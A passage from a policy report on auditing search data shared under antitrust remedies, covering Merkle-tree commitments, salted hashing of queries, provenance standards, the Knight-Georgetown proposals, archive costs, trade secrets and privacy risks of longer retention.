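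But all three checks would still succeed if the recipient also trained the model on *B*₄ and left it off the list. The tree proves that the listed batches are genuine, but it can't prove that the recipient used them or that it used nothing else. An auditor should compare the access log with the register, because the log might show a training program reading *B*₄. A program that used a leaked copy outside the environment wouldn't appear in either. The tree also can't show that the searches were real, since Google can sign a batch full of false clicks.

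If the recipient has already erased *B*₃, the auditor can confirm that the hash in the register belongs to Google's batch for that day, but has no data to examine. The commitment is therefore most useful with an archive.

### Why short queries need salt

Google could extend the tree down to single records. Proving that a record was in a batch of 1.9 billion would take 31 hashes, or about a kilobyte. A regulator could then confirm that a disputed search was in the batch without seeing the others.

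Publishing a hash of a whole batch is safe because nobody can guess 1.9 billion records, but a hash of a short query is easy to reverse. An attacker can hash likely queries, such as "jaguar habitat", until one matches, and a single modern graphics card can try about a billion per second.

Hashing each word separately is no better. Kumar and colleagues, cited by d'Entremont and colleagues, used statistics to recover part of the text of queries hashed this way. The same word always produces the same hash, so the most frequent hashes probably stand for the most frequent words.

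The solution is a salt, a long random number that Google adds to each record before hashing it:

*H*(salt ‖ record).

If Google hashed each record with a different secret 128-bit salt, an attacker would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts for each guess at a record's contents, and identical queries would produce different hashes. Google could reveal the salt for one disputed record and keep the rest secret. Deleting a salt would make that record's hash useless for checking guesses but leave the tree unchanged, so Google could keep the signed root after everyone had erased the data.

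### Standards already in use

An order could use existing standards for all of this. Croissant, the dataset format described earlier, has a field for a file's hash. PROV, a web standard from 2013, provides a common vocabulary for recording who produced a piece of data, from what, and by which process. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standard fields for a dataset's source, legal terms and permitted uses.

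Companies already use signed manifests at scale for other kinds of files. Content Credentials, a standard developed by the C2PA industry coalition, attaches a signed history to images and videos, and several camera makers and AI companies use it. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a method for signing AI models, which the chip maker Nvidia has adopted for models in its public catalogue.

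### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

In its May 2026 comments on the European draft, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, asked the Commission to state how much re-identification risk it would accept, how useful the data should be, and why it chose each threshold. The institute also wanted independent experts to keep testing the data while recipients used it, because Google would benefit from stricter rules and its rivals from looser ones. It proposed a dedicated process for disputes.

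The Commission published its reasons and a test for excessive risk, but it plans only reviews, not a standing group of experts with access to the data. Such a group could also act as the monitor for canaries or hold a key to the archive, though the institute didn't propose that.

In April 2026, the Knight-Georgetown Institute published a blueprint for the Technical Committee in the United States. Under this plan, Google's compliance officer would report regularly on how long competitors wait for access, how much data they get, how old the data are and what they complain about. The committee would test each sharing mechanism before Google put it into service and measure it against fixed benchmarks. It would treat any dispute that lasted more than 30 days as a likely problem and could take delays caused by Google to the court.

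The blueprint draws on the committee that supervised Microsoft after its antitrust case two decades ago, which had offices at the company and could read its source code. The blueprint's contributors include people from DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace, so it reflects the concerns of Google's rivals. The proposed reports track the data only until it reaches the recipient. Adding each release's manifest number to the reports and requiring recipients to keep a register would extend the tracking to the models with little extra effort, though this is an inference and not part of the blueprint.

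### Cost, secrecy and longer storage

Most of these tools are cheap to run. If an average record takes up a kilobyte, a daily batch comes to about 1.9 terabytes, and a computer that hashes a gigabyte per second could hash it in roughly half an hour. Software can write the register automatically while a model trains. An archive is more expensive because it needs storage, security and staff for years.

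Under the European price rules, that expense could be hard on small companies. According to the European Commission, recipients share recurring common costs equally. If an archive cost €600,000 a year and counted as a common cost, each of six recipients would pay €100,000, whether it had 50,000 users or 150 million. It is also unclear whether Google could charge for an archive at all, since it may charge only for the costs of making the data available to recipients. Public funding would avoid both problems, and it is reasonable for the public to pay for evidence kept for regulators.

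Trade secrets are a stronger objection to the log and the register than to the manifest. Detailed reasons for removing invalid traffic could help fraudsters evade Google's filters, and competitors could learn from a public register how often a company retrains its models and on what data. A recipient could protect itself by sending the regulator only a hash of each day's register entries. The hash wouldn't reveal the entries, but it would no longer match them if the recipient later changed one. Auditors could then read the entries in private and confirm that nobody had backdated them.

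The most serious objection is that the data would be stored for longer. Sánchez and colleagues warn that search data accumulate over the years and give attackers more time to gather one person's searches. An archive would also keep any private details that the detectors had missed. Three years of full batches would contain about two trillion records, and even a 1% sample would contain 20 billion, which is still a very attractive target.

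A preservation order would do less harm. If a website owner complained about false clicks within 13 months, the regulator could tell Google or the recipient to keep the relevant batches until it finished investigating. The rest of the data would still be deleted on schedule. The published European terms contain no such exception. Even with one, the complaint in month 20 from the earlier example would come too late.

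The evidence favours starting with signed manifests, published roots and automatic registers, because they contain no search text and need no exception to the European rules. Combined with a power to preserve disputed batches for a short time, they would let an auditor establish which data a recipient says it used and, for recent complaints, examine those data. No published proposal for either order combines these measures, and nobody has tested them together on search data.
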